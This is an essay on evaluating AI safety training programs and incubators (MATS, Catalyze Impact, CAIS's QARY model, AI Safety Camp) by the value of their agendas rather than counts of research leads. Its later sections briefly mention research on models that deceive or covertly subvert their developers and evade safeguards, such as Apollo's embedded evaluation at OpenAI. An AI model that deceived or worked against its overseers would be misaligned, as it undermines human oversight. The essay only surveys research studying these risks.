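# Judging the quality of new AI safety research agendas instead of counting research leads

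## What programs count when they count research leads

AI safety is the field that studies how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Many researchers in this young field have passed through training programs, in which newcomers spend a few months on a research project under an established researcher. To judge what these programs achieve, the people who run and fund them often count the former participants who now lead research or have founded a team. A team with an important and neglected question adds as much to this count as a team that unknowingly repeats what another group finished last year.

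### Programs, leads and agendas

In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that MATS sponsors, host Nathan Labenz calls MATS the largest talent pipeline in AI safety research. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, the current cohort spends ten weeks in Berkeley or London. Applicants choose a broad track, such as theory or policy, and then a stream within it, where one or more mentors lead projects that follow the mentors' own agenda. Fellows meet a mentor for at least an hour a week, and MATS staff called research managers help them plan and resolve problems that stall their work. Fellows who show promise can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS accepted roughly 80% of extension applicants in recent cohorts.

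A research lead is a person who chooses a research direction and is responsible for a team or project that pursues it. Most fellows are not yet leads in this sense. In one MATS stream, on benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity, the mentors assign the direction and let fellows choose the tactics. In one of the biosecurity streams, fellows have wide latitude to choose a project, but the mentor has to agree to it. MATS distinguishes "Connectors", who define new agendas, from "Iterators", who develop an agenda through experiments and analysis, and "Amplifiers", who help research teams grow. Connectors often found organizations, so a count of founders includes mostly Connectors.

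A research lead brings a team a research agenda, which is a set of linked questions, a method, and a reason why answering the questions would reduce risk from AI. One example is the agenda of Anchor Research, which Diogo Cruz founded and which took part in a program run by Catalyze Impact, an incubator for new AI safety organizations. Cruz asks how AI systems drift from their original goals over time, and whether they accidentally slip out of their constraints. His method is to run AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) for days or weeks and record how their behavior changes. The reason is that very little research examines such long runs, so a system could pass every short safety test and still go wrong later in real use. Each of these parts can be disputed separately. If an agent's behavior over an hour turned out to predict its behavior over a month, the reason would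 be much weaker, although nothing would be wrong with the questions or the method.

### The argument for producing leads

In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Kidd (2023) argued in three steps, which he called cruxes, for why a program would want to produce leads and not simply more researchers. Ryan Kidd is co-executive director of MATS and, according to MATS's *Ryan Kidd* page, also advises Catalyze Impact, so he has a stake in the answer. His memo lists points for discussion and is not a study. It concerns alignment research, the part of AI safety aimed at making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

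Kidd argues that more alignment research should run in parallel. If powerful AI arrives soon, existing teams may not have time to work through their problems one after another. Nobody has settled on the right approach, so the field needs more plans, especially for the worst case. It also needs agendas with "decorrelated failure modes", so that if one fails, the others don't necessarily fail too. Kidd adds that new funders are looking for people to run organizations and may back worse candidates if good ones are not available. He also thinks that existing organizations should stay small, because an organization that outgrows its capacity to manage research dilutes its vision. Growth therefore has to come from new groups.

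Kidd then argues that high-quality research leads are the main bottleneck. Kidd thinks research contributors and engineers are relatively easy to train or hire. Bootcamps can train them at scale because the tutors need to know machine learning, and such tutors are abundant, while alignment researchers are scarce. Leads need skills that are harder to teach. Alignment research has little "ground truth" to correct a mistaken direction, and much of the work that is ready to start could also help make AI more dangerous. A lead therefore needs a threat model (an account of how AI would cause the harm) and a theory of change (an account of how the research would prevent it), and has to revise both when a new kind of AI system appears. Kidd calls contributors a serial bottleneck and leads a parallel one, because an extra contributor speeds up an existing line of work, while an extra lead can open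 another.

His evidence for this step is a handful of observations from 2023. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, had shrunk partly because it could not train or hire more research managers. Few alignment organizations had formed despite massive interest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, had frozen hiring for a long time, then hired five people at once after one researcher joined. Anthropic was recruiting heavily, but its safety teams were still small. These cases do suggest a shortage of people who can direct others. They are weaker evidence of a shortage of new agendas, because Redwood lacked managers for the work it already had, and the researcher who preceded the five hires joined an existing institute. His claim is also in some tension with Labenz's summary of the later interview, which lists Iterators as historically in the highest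 demand. The two claims can both be true, because existing organizations hire people to extend existing agendas, and hiring demand doesn't include jobs at organizations that haven't been founded. But then hiring demand can't be evidence for the bottleneck.

The last step in Kidd's argument is that mentorship and a cohort of peers are the best way to develop leads. A mentor gives quick feedback, helps the newcomer avoid predictable mistakes and passes on unwritten knowledge. Peers offer criticism, and can pair up so that one proposes plans and the other tries to find flaws in them. Kidd wants newcomers to absorb a mentor's view of the field without deferring to it, and he notes that MATS scholars had published useful criticism of their mentors' agendas. If all three steps hold, a program like MATS should judge itself largely by the leads it produces.

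### The published figures

MATS gives its latest totals in the call for its winter 2027 cohort, which had a deadline of September 6, 2026. It counts 631 alumni and says that 10% "have co-founded active AI safety startups" and that alumni have founded more than 30 initiatives.

The 10% is a share of people, so two alumni who start one company together count twice. The word "active" excludes startups that have closed. The figure also excludes alumni who lead a team inside Anthropic or a university, although they may be research leads in the full sense. It includes co-founders who handle operations and leave the research direction to a partner. MATS also uses the word "initiatives" for what field-builders launch, so the total of 30 initiatives may include groups that do no research.

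The group that the 10% refers to is also unclear. In its call for an earlier cohort, MATS 9.0, the program applied the figure to alumni who had graduated before 2025 and named Apollo Research, Timaeus and Leap Labs among the startups. The newest call gives no graduation date. The same 10% has appeared beside totals of 446 fellows, then 527 alumni, then 631. If it applies to everyone in those totals, the number of founders rose from about 45 to about 63, but if it applies only to people who graduated before 2025, there may have been no new founders.

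MATS has also begun to recruit founders directly. The new MATS Residency has an Incubation track for researchers who are founding an agenda or an organization, and MATS says the track is not for people who want to join or extend an existing agenda. The Residency will take up to 30 people a year across its three tracks, but it isn't yet clear how many of them will become research leads.

Catalyze Impact counts eleven organizations that "participated" in its London program of winter 2024/25, but an organization could participate without having been founded there. TamperSec, one of the eleven, had been working full-time since September 2024 and also lists support from Impact Academy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a program of Entrepreneur First. It is a for-profit company that builds a tamper-detecting box for AI hardware. More Light protects insiders who speak up against AI companies,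 and AI Leadership Collective runs fellowships for employees of those companies. All three may be worth having, but none is a research team of the kind Kidd's argument concerns. At least seven of the eleven listed a single founder, so many of the organizations counted were one person with a plan and a funding target.

Constellation, a research center in Berkeley that houses more than 25 organizations, plans to take three to six founding teams per cohort in its Founders Residency, but the residency's page gives no total of teams founded. Teams get six months of desks, advice and introductions to funders, and solo founders, nonprofits and for-profits are all eligible. The residency is for founders who have already settled on what to build, whereas the earlier Constellation Incubator also accepted people who were still refining an idea. A total would therefore count a residency team the same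 as an incubator team that started from nothing, even though the incubator team had more to work out. Constellation measures its research fellowship by jobs, and the announcement *Astra Fellowship* reports that 80% of the first cohort found full-time work in AI safety.

These figures can't be added up because one is a share of people, another is a list of participants and another is a number of places. An organization can also appear on several lists, as TamperSec does through its backers, and Constellation allows its residents to be in other incubators at the same time.

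### Why programs count anyway

Counting research leads takes little effort, since a program can send its alumni a short survey or look them up. It also gives a result early. MATS surveyed 18 of the 36 scholars from its extension phase about five months after the phase ended in July 2024, and could already report that one had co-founded an organization, Decode Research. Measures that depend on the research itself take longer, and a program that has to plan its next cohort in six months cannot wait for them. For example, Manifund's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator*, the funding page for Catalyze Impact's pilot, lists a target that at least 30% of the incubated organizations would each raise more than $1 million within a year, and another that they would do good research, such as papers at leading conferences, within two years.

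A count is also easy to check. An outsider can find out whether Apollo Research exists without being able to tell whether its experiments are any good. This matters because experienced people in the field disagree about which research is promising. A program that scored its alumni by the importance of their agendas would have to trust somebody's research taste, their trained sense of which problems are worth working on, and the scores would favor that person's school of thought. With a count, somebody still has to decide what belongs to AI safety. Catalyze Impact's count of eleven, for example, includes Netholabs, which records the brain activity of mice as a step toward emulating whole brains. But deciding what to include takes much less judgment than ranking agendas.

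MATS has a further reason for leaving agendas unranked. In the interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd compares MATS to a hedge fund or, more likely, an index fund, because it holds a broad portfolio, accepts many theories of change as valid and includes a few moonshots. If nobody can tell in advance which agendas will work, equal weights are a defensible default. But the comparison supports counting less than it seems to, because a typical index fund weights each company by its market value, which many buyers and sellers have set. AI safety research has no such market, and a plain count provides no other way to weight agendas.

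### Importance and overlap

A count of research leads doesn't measure the importance of their agendas. Kidd identified "high-quality" leads as the bottleneck, but a total includes leads of any quality. This omission matters more if, as he assumes, alignment research lacks ground truth, because a lead with a mistaken threat model may continue for years before any result exposes the mistake.

The count also omits overlap with existing work. Two teams duplicate work when they ask the same question by the same method without intending a replication. Catalyze Impact's list includes a possible case of this. Jacques Thibodeau's company, then still in stealth, planned a platform of AI agents to speed up safety research, beginning with automated evaluations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Ronak Mehta's Lyra Research planned to have AI agents do safety research directly,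 and its early tasks were also automated evaluations and a standard interpretability technique. The two may have complemented each other, since one meant to equip other researchers and the other meant to do the research itself. Someone would have to read both plans to find out, because the total is eleven either way. Overlap can go unnoticed even within a single program. In its review of the 2024 extension, MATS describes new scholars who were extending an earlier scholar's research, but nobody had put them in touch with that scholar at the start.

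Research agendas can share a point of failure even when they don't duplicate each other. If five teams ask different questions but all their plans depend on researchers learning to read a model's goals from its internals, all five will fail if that cannot be done. Kidd had this problem in mind when he asked for decorrelated failure modes. Five leads with correlated agendas satisfy a count target (a goal stated as a number of leads, teams or organizations) but not his first crux.

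A funder cares about the total marginal value of a program's leads, meaning what their agendas add beyond the work that others already do. That total is the number of leads multiplied by their average marginal value, and a count measures only the number. Counting ranks two programs correctly if their averages are about equal, but it can mislead badly if they are not. For example, ten leads who each add one unit are worth the same as two who each add five, but a count puts the program with ten leads far ahead. Kidd's broader case for founders in the 2025 post *AI safety undervalues founders*, which drew objections from readers, doesn't change this arithmetic.

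To adjust a count of research leads for quality, someone has to weight each lead or agenda so that better ones count for more. Explicit models calculate this weight from estimates of how much research a person will do and how good it will be, using units such as the quality-adjusted research year. Maps of who works on which question show where a new agenda overlaps with older ones. On expert panels, several researchers rate the same agendas, which also shows how closely they agree. Records of uptake show whether people outside a team use its results, tools or ideas. Funders can also grade each grant years later, when its results are known.

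## Models that weight research by its value

An explicit model can build the weight of an agenda by multiplying four estimates:

value of an agenda = importance × chance of success × ability × marginal share

Importance is how much risk from AI would fall if somebody solved the agenda's problem. The chance of success is the probability that a team of average ability would solve it. Ability adjusts that probability for the actual team, so an average team gets 1 and a team 1.5 times as likely to succeed gets 1.5. The marginal share is the fraction of the benefit that other researchers would not have produced anyway. A program's weighted total is the sum of the values of its leads' agendas, which equals a plain count of leads if every agenda has a value of 1.

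Suppose a problem has an importance of 100 and an average team has a 10% chance of solving it. If nobody else is working on it, the team's agenda is worth 10. If others would probably solve it anyway and the team's marginal share is only 0.2, the agenda is worth 2, or 3 for a team with an ability of 1.5. An average team on a neglected problem can therefore be worth more than an excellent team on a crowded one. Kidd warned that some safety work could help make AI more dangerous. Such work would have negative importance, so adding a research lead can lower the weighted total even though it raises the count.

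### Five teams on one problem or on five

The marginal share is hard to estimate because it depends on what everyone else does. Suppose five teams each have a 0.2 probability of solving the problem they work on. If all five work independently on the same problem, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67. The first team adds 0.2 to the chance of a solution. The second adds only 0.16, because its success matters only if the first team fails, and the fifth adds 0.08. If the teams instead work on five equally important problems, they solve one problem on average.

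These figures change if the teams can fail for the same reason. Suppose all five rely on one assumption, and they all succeed if it holds and all fail if it doesn't. If they work on a single problem, four of the teams add nothing, and the expected value is 0.2. If they work on five different problems, the expected value stays at 1.0, but they solve all five with probability 0.2 and none with probability 0.8. So when teams work on different problems, Kidd's decorrelated failure modes don't raise the expected value, but they lower the risk of solving nothing from 0.8 to 0.33 if the teams are fully independent.

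Unequal importance can reverse the ranking. If one problem is worth ten times as much as each of the others, five independent teams on that problem are worth 6.7, compared with 2.8 for one team on each problem.

| Where the five teams work | Value if they fail independently | Value if they succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| All on one problem worth 1 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| One each on five problems worth 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
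| All on one problem worth 10 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| One on a problem worth 10, four on problems worth 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

If the teams succeed or fail independently, concentrating them on the big problem becomes better than spreading them out once that problem is worth about 1.7 times as much as each of the others. At ten times, a funder should assign the first eleven teams to it before assigning any elsewhere. But if the teams succeed or fail together, spreading them out is better even at ten times, with an expected value of 2.8 compared with 2.0. Counting leads gives five in every case. Several teams on one question may therefore be a waste or the best use of them, and a map of the research isn't enough to tell which without estimates of the question's importance and of how likely the teams are to fail together.

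### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does safety research and runs programs to grow the field, commissioned a more detailed model and published it in July 2023. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community. The scientist works now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of making AI systems withstand inputs meant to fool them.

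The modelers convert other work into this unit with a series of multipliers. An hour from a professor counts as ten hours from a scientist, and an hour from an engineer or a PhD student counts as a tenth of one. Relevance is 1 for adversarial robustness, 10 for research on trojans (hidden behaviors that somebody has planted in a model), and 0 for topics that CAIS considers to have limited relevance to safety. A researcher's early years count for less than the peak years, and distant years count for less because the researcher may have left AI by then. Each year of delay also takes off 20%, so a year of research today is worth about six years of the same research eight years from now. Put together:

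QARYs per participant = researcher type × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research labor × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

The benefit of a program is the total for its participants minus the total that the same people would have produced without it.

For its first baseline, CAIS imagined spending $500,000 to have one scientist, ten times as able as average, work on trojans for a year instead of on a topic with a relevance of 0. Multiplying ability by relevance gives 100, and adjusting for time and productivity reduces this to 84 QARYs, or about 170 per $1 million. The second baseline is funding a PhD student of the same ability for five years. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) compares these baselines with four student programs, and a companion analysis compares them with three programs for professionals.

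| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship: ten days and a scholarship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS: summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge: a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
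| Safety workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Baseline: one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Baseline: one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The Atlas Fellowship scores low mainly because it spent so much per student, but also because the model excludes any benefit from its aims other than technical safety research. MLSS scores low because the modelers expected it to change little about what its students would later work on. The student group, a composite of several real ones, benefits from having many participants for its cost and from including PhD students, who start research sooner. The 20% discount rate strongly affects this comparison. Someone who thinks research will become more valuable as AI systems advance could use a negative discount rate, and at very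 low rates the undergraduate stipends beat even the social.

Relevance can change the results more than any other input. The modelers note that two plausible views of which topics matter could lead to estimates of a program's benefit that differ by three orders of magnitude. They also scored a hypothetical prize that resembled the Trojan Detection Challenge but had $15,000 less in awards and a different topic, power aversion in AI systems, with a relevance of 100 instead of 10. The hypothetical prize scored 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, about 25 times the score of the real one. Most of that gap comes from CAIS's opinion that power aversion is ten times as relevant as trojan detection.

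### Why a $5,200 social scores 29,000

The social cost about $15 per participant, compared with roughly $200 for the workshop and $300 for the prize. CAIS counted anyone who stayed for more than about five minutes as an attendee. Many attendees were professors, and the weights for researcher type more than doubled the score. The modelers also assumed that the event would shift attendees toward more relevant topics for years afterward. A reader who went through the code found that this shift raised their average relevance by about 25%, from 0.206 to 0.257. After discounting, the benefit comes to about half a QARY per attendee and 150 QARYs in total. At a cost of $5,200, that is about 29,000 QARYs per $1 million.

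The figure looks stranger than it is because it is scaled to a budget of $1 million, which would pay for about 190 such socials. The modelers expected socials to scale much less well than workshops and prizes. But half a year of research is still a lot to expect from one social event. The same reader called it surprising and traced it to a line of code that seemed to set a shift in relevance of 0.2 for 103 out of 400 attendees. The reader asked where those values came from and noted that the code elsewhere produced about 312 attendees on average. The benefit is proportional to the shift, so if the true shift were a tenth as large, the social would score 2,900 and fall below the workshop.

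Another reader asked a similar question. The modelers replied that they had asked people with experience of these programs to guess what participants worked on before and after, and had then applied CAIS's relevance ratings. They added that the ranking of programs depends little on these guesses, because the assumed shifts differ by a factor of about 2 while costs per participant differ by a factor of about 20. The reader objected that a workshop that really changed a hundred times as many minds as a social would surely rank differently. This objection seems right, because the factor of 2 comes from the same guesses and so can't show that they don't matter.

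### Objections to the ability settings and baselines

The modelers set ability to 1 for everyone in the professional programs. In the student programs, they gave each group an average between 0.9 and 1.5, and a reader asked how they had arrived at these numbers. They used 10 for the baselines. Several readers found it hard to believe that one funded scientist could produce 84 research years in a year. oliver z confirmed on the forum that the figure came from multiplying a relevance of 10 by an ability of 10, and said ability was 10 because the funder would select someone ten times better than the average research scientist. In the last comment in the thread, another reader reported that every ability setting in the published code was 1 and asked where the 10 was.

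Setting ability to 1 would change some of the conclusions. The scientist baseline would fall from 170 to 17 QARYs per $1 million and the PhD baseline from 35 to 3.5. MLSS, at 19, would then slightly beat the scientist, and the Atlas Fellowship, at 4.7, would beat the PhD student, although both programs fall below both baselines in the published table. The professional programs beat the baselines at either setting, so the higher setting is a cautious choice for them.

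The weights for researcher type also have little support. oliver z defended valuing an average scientist at ten times an average new PhD by arguing that few PhDs become scientists and that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations. But part of that gap exists because scientists have had more years to collect citations.

### What QARYs leave out about research leads

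Of the four parts of the formula, the modelers combine importance and the chance of success into relevance, and split ability into researcher type, ability and productivity. They account for marginal value only partly, because the model subtracts what a participant would have done without the program but not what other researchers would have done without the participant. The model therefore gives five equally able teams the same number of QARYs whether they work on one problem or on five equally relevant ones, even if they succeed or fail together. It accounts for crowding only through the discount rate, which the modelers justify partly by arguing that early researchers can influence the direction of a small subfield more than later ones can.

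The model also has no category for research leads. A founder who directs four engineers would presumably count as a scientist, with a weight of 1, while a professor has a weight of 10. Someone could add a weight for founders, but it would be another guess, and it would largely determine the result for a program like MATS.

CAIS presented the work as "a starting point for discussion, not a final verdict" and described its assumptions as first-pass guesses. It said in 2023 that the models had helped it evaluate programs. A reader later asked whether CAIS had changed its programs because of the results or still used the approach, but apparently got no answer. CAIS seems not to have updated the models since. In April 2024, the Centre for Effective Altruism linked to *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* when it was looking for a co-founder for a spin-off that would support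 AI safety groups. QARYs are best read as an early attempt that stated its assumptions clearly enough for outsiders to find the weak ones.

### Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online program in which research leads propose projects and newcomers join them. Its ninth edition had 130 participants on 26 projects. The organizers ran that edition without funding and hired Arb Research, a research firm, to assess the camp's impact. *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, published by the organizers in early 2024, gives a preliminary result of one new AI safety researcher per $12,000 to $30,000. A former participant commented on the post that Arb mostly asked alumni what they thought of the camp and what they were doing now.

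Arb's measure divides the number of researchers by cost, without weighting their work. In a comment thread, its author proposed a conversion to QARYs. If a new researcher does 10 years of quality-adjusted, time-discounted work and costs $30,000, the camp produces 333 QARYs per $1 million. A commenter objected that 10 years was impossible on CAIS's terms, because at a 20% annual discount even an endless career adds up to only 5 years, and added that CAIS counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Arb's author then cut the 10 years to 4.5 and assumed that half the alumni became scientists and the rest contributed nothing, which gave about 75 QARYs per $1 million. A three-year delay before the research starts would roughly halve that figure.

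So the result fell from 333 to below 40 without any new evidence about the camp. At a cost of $12,000 per researcher, each of these figures would be 2.5 times as high. The conversion also leaves relevance at 1 and assumes that none of the alumni would have done safety research without the camp. If they all worked on topics that CAIS rates at 10, the 75 would become 750, more than double the score of the undergraduate stipends. Arb's author thought the first result, 333, was similar to CAIS's estimate for MLSS, but the published estimate for MLSS is 19. The result is close to the estimate for undergraduate stipends, which is 340.

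Commenters on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* also questioned Arb's independence because the camp had paid for the assessment. One thought that even a single payment makes evaluators reluctant to publish bad news. The organizers answered that they had asked for an honest evaluation and that the main evaluator had no connection with the camp, though another person at Arb had taken part in early editions. They agreed that readers should treat the result with some skepticism.

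An evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund, which had funded earlier camps, instead judged the proposed research leads one by one. He recommended against funding because he was excited about only a small fraction of them and thought the group as a whole was markedly worse than in past years. He considered the record of past camps but set it aside because the new leads didn't seem to come from the same pool. One of the organizers defended the looser selection because she thinks the solution to alignment may be something nobody has thought of yet. She accepts a project if its lead has a theory of change and a reasonable plan. The evaluator's approach in effect uses one expert's scores as the weights, so it depends on how good that expert's judgment is.

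### How unequal research is

Another commenter argued that an assessment should estimate the total value of new researchers' work instead of counting the researchers, because a few people account for most of the impact. The organizer agreed that this was important. She said that the camp had some very successful alumni and that she had asked Arb to interview them, but she wasn't sure how successful they would have been without the camp.

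Researchers differ widely in how much they publish. Lotka's law is a rule of thumb that the number of authors with n papers is proportional to 1/n², so for every 100 authors with one paper, there are 25 with two and one with ten. If the law held without an upper limit, the average number of papers per author would be infinite, because larger samples would keep including authors prolific enough to raise the average. Kyvik (1989) found that about 20% of tenured faculty at Norwegian universities produced half of all output, and that the more productive half produced almost 85%. The top fifth therefore published about eight times as much per person as the bottom half.

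Researchers may differ much more in the value of their work than in the number of papers they publish. CAIS's modelers thought it might be reasonable to say, after seeing researchers' publication records, that their abilities differ by several orders of magnitude, but they were much less confident that anyone could tell in advance. Citations are one sign of influence, but older papers and papers on popular topics also get more of them, so citation counts don't measure how unequal the value of safety research is.

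A made-up example shows why this matters for small programs. Suppose that 1 lead in 20 is a "star" who produces research worth 100, and every other lead produces research worth 1. The true average is then about 6. A program with five leads has a 77% chance of having no star, which gives it an average of 1. With one star, its average is 20.8. A program with ten leads has a 60% chance of having no star, and with one star its average is 10.9. Neither program's average can be close to 6. If two programs of equal quality have five leads each, there is a 35% chance that only one of them has a star, and that program would appear at least twenty times better than the other.

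The average becomes more reliable only slowly as leads are added. It would take about 210 leads to bring the standard error, the typical error of the average, down to a quarter of the true average. Even for MATS, with perhaps 63 founders, the standard error would be almost half of the true average. If inequality were as mild as in Kyvik's data, the average over ten leads would typically be off by only about 30%. How much a small program can learn from its own results therefore depends on whether the value of research is spread more like papers or more like the made-up stars.

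Counting leads can still work when value is heavy-tailed, as long as every program's leads are equally likely to be stars, because each lead then has the same expected value. The commenter's objection holds if the chances differ. In the same example, a program whose leads are stars 1 time in 10 is worth nearly twice as much per lead as one whose leads are stars 1 time in 20. But the better program has about a 35% chance of producing no star in its first ten leads, so a funder who waits for results could easily drop it.

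## Maps of research agendas and what they show about duplication

To estimate an agenda's marginal share, we need to know who else is doing the same work. Several people have drawn maps of AI safety that sort papers or projects under headings such as interpretability and evaluations. Teams under the same heading may be asking quite different questions, so a long list does not necessarily mean duplication.

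### How to tell whether two agendas duplicate each other

An assessor can check whether two teams are duplicating each other's work by comparing their questions and methods, the threats they address and the results they expect.

The hard part of comparing research questions is deciding how narrowly to state them. All interpretability teams duplicate each other if the question is "What happens inside a language model?", but almost none do if the question is about one layer of one model. One way to judge whether two teams are asking the same question is to imagine that one of them publishes a convincing answer tomorrow. If the other would then drop its project or change it a lot, their questions are the same for practical purposes.

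Teams working on the same question may use different methods. Arb Research, the firm that assessed AI Safety Camp, also maps the field every year. Its latest edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), contains an example. Some researchers try to catch deceptive models by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Others try to decode what the model believes from its activations, the numbers it computes internally. The first method works only if the written reasoning matches the real reasoning. The second instead requires the model's beliefs to be readable in its activations. Either could work where the other fails, so a funder who cut one as a duplicate would lose some of the independence that Kidd wanted.

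Comparing threats is less decisive, because two teams can do the same work for different reasons. One agenda in the review filters harmful material out of training data. Another tries to prevent people from removing the safety features of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Arb Research links the first agenda to the difficulty of specifying human values, and the second to the risk that somebody else releases an unsafe system first. But the second agenda also works mainly by changing the training data, so that the model never learns dangerous knowledge. Two teams listed under these different headings could therefore run the same experiment, in which they filter out virology and then test whether further training brings it back.

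Expected results can distinguish teams that otherwise look alike. Of the two companies on Catalyze Impact's list that planned to automate interpretability, one expected to deliver a platform and the other expected to deliver findings.

A replication can match the original work on all four points, but it differs from a duplicate because the second team knows about the first and sets out to check its result. The second team should name the earlier result in its plan and say what outcome would count against it. A team that first hears of the earlier work from a reviewer has duplicated it, although its result may still serve as an accidental check.

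### Apollo Research and Goodfire at OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations to assess its models from within the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, describes the plans. Apollo Research, a startup founded by MATS alumni, will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will also embed some of its researchers there.

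| | Apollo Research | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could a model covertly work against its developers, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | What is happening inside a model during a training run? |
| Method | Examine training data, checkpoints, test results and records of internal use | Analyze the model's internals with Goodfire's own platform |
| Threat | Subversion by the model | Faults in training, which may include subversion |
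| Expected result | Judgments on four claims about subversion, in two published reports | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |

Apollo and Goodfire use different methods and ask mostly different questions, so they don't duplicate each other, even though a map with broad headings could put both under "independent evaluation". Their work comes closest on one of Apollo's four claims, that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers. If Goodfire noticed a tendency to deceive forming during a training run, that would be evidence about Apollo's claim from a different method, and OpenAI would be better off having both. If Goodfire also searched the training data for rewards that favor subversion, the two teams' work would be much closer to duplication.

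Each of the four organizations has its own focus. A single client that signs all the agreements can arrange this fairly easily, but independently founded research groups usually have nobody to divide the work among them.

### What a theme label leaves out

*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) maps the projects that newcomers can join. Garg had read many project descriptions while applying for research assistant jobs in AI safety. The analysis covers projects and mentor streams from the public lists of the MATS, AI Safety Camp, SPAR and Pivotal fellowships. Garg labeled each one with research themes and used the labels to see where the field is "betting on training the next line of researchers".

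Listing fellowship projects has an advantage over counting papers, because fellowships announce projects before there are results to publish, so a new lead can see competing work earlier. But the entries differ in size. A MATS stream can contain several projects, so it isn't equivalent to a single project at AI Safety Camp. A mentor who recruits through two programs may also appear twice with the same work.

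The bigger limitation is that a theme usually covers only one of the four points in the test. "Interpretability" is a family of methods, "deception" is a threat, and "value learning" is closer to a question. Two projects labelled "interpretability" may therefore have very little in common. One might try to reverse engineer a model completely. The other might take the alternative approach that Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes, using lightweight tools on concrete safety problems. A high share for a theme shows where to look for duplicates, but somebody still has to read the project descriptions to find them.

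The labels also depend on who assigns them. A postdoc at CHAI, an academic AI safety center, posted *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) and called it imperfect and probably biased toward the areas they knew best. One of its categories, on teaching models human-aligned objectives, includes both constitutional AI (training a model on written principles) and inverse reinforcement learning (inferring goals from behavior). The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has a separate agenda for written principles and puts work on learning reward functions elsewhere. Projects that share a category on the first map could therefore be in different categories on the second.

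In the winter 2023/24 MATS program, 52% of scholars' presentations featured interpretability. MATS thought this was too much and planned to shift its portfolio away from interpretability and support more AI governance mentors. It already accepted that a mentor's marginal value depends on which other mentors it selects. But MATS chose its mentors first and then picked scholars to fit them, so the 52% reflects which mentors it had and how many scholars each could take. That figure isn't evidence that newcomers independently judged interpretability to be half of the problem. The same caution applies to Garg's data, because a theme with many willing mentors will have many projects.

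### Crowded and thin areas

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers the year to November 30, 2025. The reviewers went through every alignment paper on the main preprint server and every post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, as well as a year of Twitter. They collected more than 2,000 links and kept about 700. They then grouped the work into agendas and listed "some outputs" for each, mostly papers and blog posts. Adding up the lists, and leaving out the separate entries for AI companies, gives these totals:

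| Branch | Agendas | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety: shaping and controlling how models behave | 25 | 222 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 |
| Theory, including corrigibility (whether an AI accepts correction) | 9 | 65 |
| Alignment with many AIs, people or institutions | 6 | 62 |
| Using AI to make AI safe | 5 | 25 |
| Safety by construction: designs meant to come with assurances | 3 | 13 |

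Interpretability and evaluations together account for half of the 772 entries. Some agendas are much more crowded than others. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack current models to see what goes wrong, has 57 outputs. Sparse coding, an interpretability technique, has 44, and general capability evaluations have 34. Scientist AI (a plan for powerful AI systems that make predictions but don't pursue goals) and training models to explain their own internals have two each, and evaluations of whether an AI can copy itself have three.

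These counts cover publications, which can be a poor guide to how many people work on an agenda. The reviewers estimate that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, the routine adjustment of models after their initial training, which includes the work of most AI companies' post-training teams. The two entries on it, for work during and after initial training, list only 18 outputs between them. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) estimates that 2 to 20 full-time researchers study how weaker models could supervise stronger ones, and that agenda has four outputs. By these estimates, iterative alignment has at least 25 times as many people but only 4.5 times as many outputs. A funder who used publications to find neglected areas would badly underestimate how many people already work on it.

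Another way to look for gaps is to ask which problems the agendas would solve. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) connects 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and only 6 to corrigibility. The reviewers describe these links as their best guesses. The 24 include written constitutions for models, the filtering of training data and sparse coding, which are hardly substitutes for one another. Corrigibility looks less crowded on this measure, but several of the teams working on it could still be doing the same thing.

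An area may also look thin on the map because the review doesn't cover it. The review excludes misuse, policy, security and automated cybersecurity, so it leaves out TamperSec's hardware and the MATS stream on defensive cybersecurity. It relies on public information, and the reviewers admit that they mostly capture work on problems that somebody can already write a paper about. This seriously limits its use for judging new leads, because unusual early agendas are the most likely to be missing. Even an area within the review's scope may be thin because competent people looked at it and gave up. The review's "graveyard" of inactive agendas could help a new lead avoid repeating an abandoned approach.

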